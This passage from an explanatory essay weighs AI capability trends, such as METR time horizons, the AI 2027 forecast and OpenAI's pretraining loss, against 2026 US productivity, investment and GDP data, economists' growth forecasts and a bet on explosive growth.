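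Progress has since been faster. METR (2026) revised its task set in January, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over five years, task length would grow about 400-fold with a seven-month doubling time and about 1.5 million-fold with an 89-day one. Both rates come from METR's data, and they differ mainly in the year from which the trend is measured.

The speed-up was hard to establish at first. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months. It notes that the first evidence of a speed-up came from only six data points, though METR's later update confirmed it. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. AI companies also train their models on similar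 tasks.

Reanalyses of the data support the trend in time horizons more than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

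Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks, those that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI developer than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through the two-to-30-minute range between 2022 and early 2025, so some of the growth in their measured time horizons in those years may have come from the unevenness of the scale, but that can't explain fast growth since then.

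*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, because METR had few tasks that long. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models' ability kept growing exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but that models did worse on work requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

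### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 a group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. One version of its timeline model has task length growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a time $T$, the whole endless series takes

$$T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10\,T$$

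This is the same kind of curve as the 1960 population formula, with an exponent of about 6.6 instead of 0.99. The shape of the data is not the only argument for it. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks might need little more to work for several months.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal objected that about a dozen data points can't establish such a curve, and that the assumed shape largely determines the date. For example, suppose a model can handle 15-minute tasks, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Task length then reaches a working month of 167 hours after 25 months. Starting from 15-second tasks instead would delay that date by only seven months. If every doubling took four months, the same change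 would delay it by two years.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted several of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but still saw good reasons to expect a speed-up. In December 2025 the group replaced it with a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. A simplified version in METR's *Notes*, which still has eight parameters, gives 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

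Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later addressed this dispute by fitting eight curves, including exponential and hyperbolic ones, to early data on four measures of AI ability and scoring them mainly on how well they predicted the next six months. Three measures, including METR's, had accelerated. Two straight lines (on a logarithmic scale for task length) described those three best, one for older models and a steeper one for models trained to reason step by step. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data couldn't determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

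Early results counted against the steeper curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's August 2025 time horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes at an 80% success rate, and a reply notes that the *AI 2027* curve reached four hours by the end of the year. A later fit in *sorenj's shortform*, which starts with a model from March 2024, shows progress close to the *AI 2027* curve. Whether the forecast looks right therefore depends on the success rate and the starting model.

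### A trend that was too slow

Extending a trend can also produce a forecast that is too low. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage known as pretraining, and measure the result by its loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Lower loss means better predictions. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code.

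Cotra and Denain's METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), found that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Over the nine months after the change, the new trend line fell by almost 0.12, whereas the old one would have fallen by less than 0.02.

The old trend may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI made progress in later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast rate should fade once OpenAI has caught up. Toby Ord has suggested that the break in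 the trend could be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample is small.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train models to solve problems and write code. Broader indices of ability show no matching break in 2026. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss data and the indices would therefore lead a forecaster to different conclusions about 2026, and the new loss trend is less than a year old.

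### Trusting the lines

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made a well-known case for trusting the trends in "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" (September 2025). He compared people who dismissed AI because it still made obvious mistakes with people who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because there were few cases. He extended METR's trend by less than a year and predicted that models would be able to work alone for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. On METR's central estimate, Opus 4.6 reached eight hours in February 2026.

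Other forecasts that relied on the trend were too cautious. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* finds that several leading models of 2025 reached their predicted task lengths one to three months early. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. By March she thought her forecast was much too low.

These successes cover horizons of about a year, over which extrapolating technology trends usually works and errors have little time to build up. The comparison with COVID-19 also counts against longer forecasts, since the early exponential was accurate for weeks but badly wrong over a year. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives a reason for caution about the recent acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which looks more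 like two firms adopting the same training method at different times than like growth that feeds on itself.

A more serious problem is what the measured tasks leave out. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated task lengths with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation for September 2026 gave almost 27 hours, while the companies' own figures imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Part of the gap arises because Naam converts scores on a different index into task lengths, and some of the tasks staff attempted may have been impossible. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to ignore, and Naam finds that it is growing.

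Other evidence supports this. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes a standard set of automated tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

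## What the economy and forecasters showed by late 2026

If AI were already raising growth, national statistics would eventually show it. In late 2026 the US economy was growing well but not unusually fast, even though the United States spends the most on AI.

### Output and productivity

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1% over the three months, whereas growth of 30% a year would require a rise of 6.8% every quarter.

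U.S. GDP has grown at an average annual rate of 3.1% since 1947 (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). Quarterly growth rates have ranged from 0.1% to 4.3% since the start of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026), so one strong quarter is weak evidence of a new trend.

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide to AI's effect because it leaves out growth from people working more. The table's figures cover businesses outside farming and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December.

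| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

BLS had first estimated growth over the latest year at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The revision of 0.3 percentage points is about four times the 0.07 points that Acemoglu expects AI to add in a year, so an effect that small could easily go undetected in official figures.

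Productivity growth has improved since the 2010s, but much of the improvement came before businesses had generative AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's effects on aggregate productivity appear small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They completed most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. They also expect AI eventually to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and think most of the transition lies ahead.

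Shallow use explains part of the small effect. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ's summary of the paper, more than 40% of American workers use AI at work, but only about 10% use it daily. The US Census Bureau finds that about 20% of firms use it, while estimates from other surveys range from 58% to 78%, depending on wording and sample. In Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues' *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), a survey of executives, measured gains were smaller than executives perceived.

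The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. But the sector produces only about a twentieth of US output, so a rise of five percentage points in its productivity growth would raise national growth by about a quarter of a point.

### Growth from building and growth from using

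AI's effect on investment is much easier to see. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the third quarter, business spending on computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, while housing investment fell by 3.3%. This spending can raise growth before AI makes anyone more productive.

Suppose companies that built no data centres last year spend $100 billion on them this year, half of it on imported equipment. GDP includes the $100 billion as investment but subtracts the $50 billion of imports, so it rises by $50 billion. This spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising, so if the companies spend the same amount next year, GDP stays at the higher level but gets no further increase from data centres.

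If a firm's staff produce 2% more per hour with AI, that gain can last after data-centre construction stops, and it may grow as the systems improve. A data centre that investors fund in the hope of later profits raises GDP while builders work on it, but it completes the feedback loop in the growth models only if customers find enough valuable uses for it.

Imports offset much of the immediate boost to GDP from AI investment. Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of data-centre spending goes on imports, according to the JRJ summary. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that additional AI-related imports roughly offset additional AI-related investment in the third-quarter GDP accounts.

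In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the construction boom. He finds that the boom has raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. His simulation leaves out productivity gains from AI, which he thinks are beginning to appear but are small and debatable. He also warns that a fall in AI shares could reverse much of the boost.

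The next table tracks investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, using figures from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The 2025 total is lower than the calendar-year figure given earlier for four of these companies, partly because Microsoft's accounting year ends in June.

| Year | Investment, $ billion | Growth | Increase, $ billion |
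|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 51% | 76 |
| 2025 | 381 | 69% | 155 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 98% | 374 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 44% | 335 |

Investment would reach a record in 2027 but rise by less than in 2026, so its direct contribution to growth would probably shrink. Morgan Stanley's forecasts, which the JRJ summary also reports, cover more companies and put the slowdown a year later, with spending rising by about $710 billion in 2027 and by only $110 billion in 2028.

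Suppliers are already under strain. The wait for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that almost all new American manufacturing capacity is in computers, communications equipment and chips, which make up about 3% of manufacturing output. In other industries, buyers face higher prices or turn to imports. The simplest growth models leave out these strains because they assume firms can turn any amount of output into more machines at a constant price.

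### What the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter use the same investment figures to infer what companies expect from AI. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so a surge in investment shows how much the company expects its productivity to rise. They calculate that the spending projected through 2027 breaks even only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold.

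That rise alone would add a total of about five percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, or a little over one point a year. Wachter and Wachter then allow a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two later years. In their most extreme scenario, "singularity", the total reaches 58 points according to the abstract but about 40 according to the introduction. Spread over four years, 58 points is about 12 a year, well short of explosive growth. They expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a very wide range.

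Their method has the advantage of using decisions that cost companies money. But those decisions reflect what managers hope for, or fear that rivals will achieve, and managers can be wrong. American utilities in the early 1970s ordered power stations because they expected demand to keep doubling. Anyone who inferred future demand from those orders would have mistaken a bad forecast for evidence. Wachter and Wachter also had to estimate the 2027 figures, since none of the five companies had published formal guidance for that year.

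### Bottleneck or lag

AI's measured abilities have improved far faster than national productivity. The length of tasks that leading models can finish has been doubling every few months. People who expect bottlenecks see this gap as evidence of weak links. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, find that industries more exposed to AI have faster productivity growth, but their lead has been fairly steady over time, so AI may have little to do with it.

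People who expect a lag consider the same gap normal for a new technology. Firms have to retrain staff and reorganise work before they benefit, and official statistics miss much of the value of that effort. Measured productivity can therefore stay low or dip before it rises. Factories took around 30 years to get large productivity gains from electricity.

Small effects in 2026 are consistent with both explanations, so they can't show which is right. They do count against forecasts with almost no lag, such as the default GATE projection of 23% world growth in 2027. A delay like electricity's, of 20 or 30 years, would put AI's main effects in the 2040s or later. Anyone who expects explosive growth by the early 2030s therefore needs a reason to think AI will spread much faster. Besiroglu has argued that firms needn't reorganise much around a system that can do whatever a person can, but firms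 did not yet have such a system in 2026.

### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of expectations. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters whose past predictions had been very accurate, and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected US output to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

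Respondents made these modest forecasts even though they took the prospect of AI progress seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that economists gave a 47% chance to moderate progress by 2030, in which AI finishes five-day coding tasks and runs laboratories semi-autonomously. They gave another 14% to rapid progress, in which AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

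Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist forecast annual growth of only 3.5%, and experts as a whole forecast around 4%. Economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Growth of 3.5% rather than 2.5% would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. That is a large gain, but in many growth models the extensive automation assumed in this scenario would produce explosive growth.

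Economists cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and people leaving work as reasons to doubt rapid growth. Several also doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had sustained it. That argument only extrapolates from the past growth of economies without artificial workers. The other reasons are stronger because they are based on things that could hold growth back.

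Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it will arrive. News of faster AI progress may therefore change their growth forecasts very little. If we treat the medians as averages, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would lift economists' growth forecast from 2.5% to only about 2.9%.

Earlier surveys, such as the one Davidson examined, didn't ask about extreme outcomes, so they are poor evidence about them. Karger and colleagues did ask about rapid progress, but an 80% range omits the highest tenth of outcomes, so an economist who gave explosive growth a 9% chance could report an upper limit of 7% growth.

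### From a fraction of a point to 30

Published forecasts differ far more than the survey medians. The economist Tom Cunningham gathered 14 forecasts in a draft, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025). The table shows seven of them, by Acemoglu; the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group); the OECD; the bank Goldman Sachs; Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek; Korinek and Suh; and Epoch AI.

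| Forecast | Extra growth, percentage points a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | AI profitably does 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | Firms eventually automate 23% of exposed tasks |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | AI cuts the cost of affected tasks by 30% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | Cognitive workers become 30% more productive, and innovation speeds up |
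| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE, 2025 | 30 | Vast investment automates most tasks within two decades |

The 14 forecasts measure different things, including GDP and productivity. The two largest figures appear to be total growth rates, so the extra growth they imply would be two or three points lower. No forecast falls between 2.8 and 18 points. The lower forecasts mostly estimate savings on work as firms now organise it, while the two largest assume that machines take over nearly all work.

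Acemoglu's arithmetic shows why his forecast is so low. He assumes that AI affects 20% of tasks and that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI saves 27% of labour costs on those tasks, and labour is a little over half of total costs, the gain is about 0.7% over the decade. The calculation is reasonable for AI that performs a fixed set of tasks, but it leaves out AI that learns new tasks or speeds up research.

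Modelers also don't always expect what their models project. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, said he didn't personally expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next decade.

### The bet on 15% growth

Moll's $40,000 is part of a larger bet that five people made in August 2026. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked a total of $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the fast-growth side wins if US output per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The peak has to be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At the usual 2% a year, a rise of 15% takes about seven years.

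If $p$ is the probability of such growth, the fast-growth side breaks even when

$$240{,}000\,p = 60{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which gives 20%. Even for bettors who care only about the expected number of dollars, taking a side shows whether their estimate is above or below 20%, but not how far from it.

Money may also be worth less to people in a fast-growing economy, because they will be richer or because AI will have changed what money can buy. If a dollar is worth $v$ times as much to them there as in a slow-growing economy, the break-even probability becomes

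$$p = \frac{60}{60 + 240\,v}$$

It rises to 33% when $v$ is one half and to 50% when $v$ is one quarter. The terms adjust the stakes for inflation, but that doesn't remove this effect. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or related risks, where their value could change differently.

No third party holds the stakes, so each bettor also has to trust the other side to pay years later. The total mostly reflects one man's willingness to bet, because Ho supplied $200,000 of the $240,000. The bet concerns a single year of American growth per person, so the fast-growth side could win without world output ever growing by 30%.

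### What to watch before 2033

A change in trend should show up in growth rates before it shows up in levels, as it did when world population departed from the doomsday formula. Suppose growth in output per person rises smoothly from 2% a year at the end of 2026 to 15% at the end of 2033, doubling about every 2.4 years. It would pass 4% in 2029 and 8% in late 2031. When it passed 4%, output per person would still be only about 2% above its old trend, and data revisions could partly hide that difference.

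| Reading | Late 2026 | Would support fast growth | Would support bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour over several years | 2.3% a year since 2019 | Passes 4% by about 2029 and keeps rising | Stays at 2–3% as AI improves |
| Productivity in industries most exposed to AI | Growing faster, with a fairly steady lead | Lead widens, then other industries speed up | Lead widens, but other industries don't follow |
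| Daily use of AI at work | About 10% of workers | Spreads, and productivity follows | Spreads without much effect on productivity |
| Supply of chips and power equipment | Rising prices and long waits | Supply catches up while investment keeps growing | Shortages persist or spread |
| Investment by AI companies | Nearly doubling in 2026 | Continues to grow out of customers' spending | Stalls before productivity rises |

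Daily use is the best measure for telling whether low productivity growth reflects a lag or a bottleneck. While few people use AI intensively, low growth is compatible with both. A lag would be a much less convincing explanation if productivity still grew by only 2% after most workers had come to use AI every day and firms had had several years to reorganise around it.

Workers received 52.7% of output as pay in the third quarter, the lowest share since BLS's records began in 1947. Models in which machines replace people predict such a fall, but the figure is harder to interpret because the share was already declining long before generative AI. A further fall would support those models only if it came with faster productivity growth in the industries that use AI most.

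A sudden acceleration might not give the several years' warning that a smooth one would. If AI became able to do most jobs only in 2032, productivity growth in 2029 could look normal. Low growth until then would be strong evidence against a gradual takeoff but much weaker evidence against a late, abrupt one.
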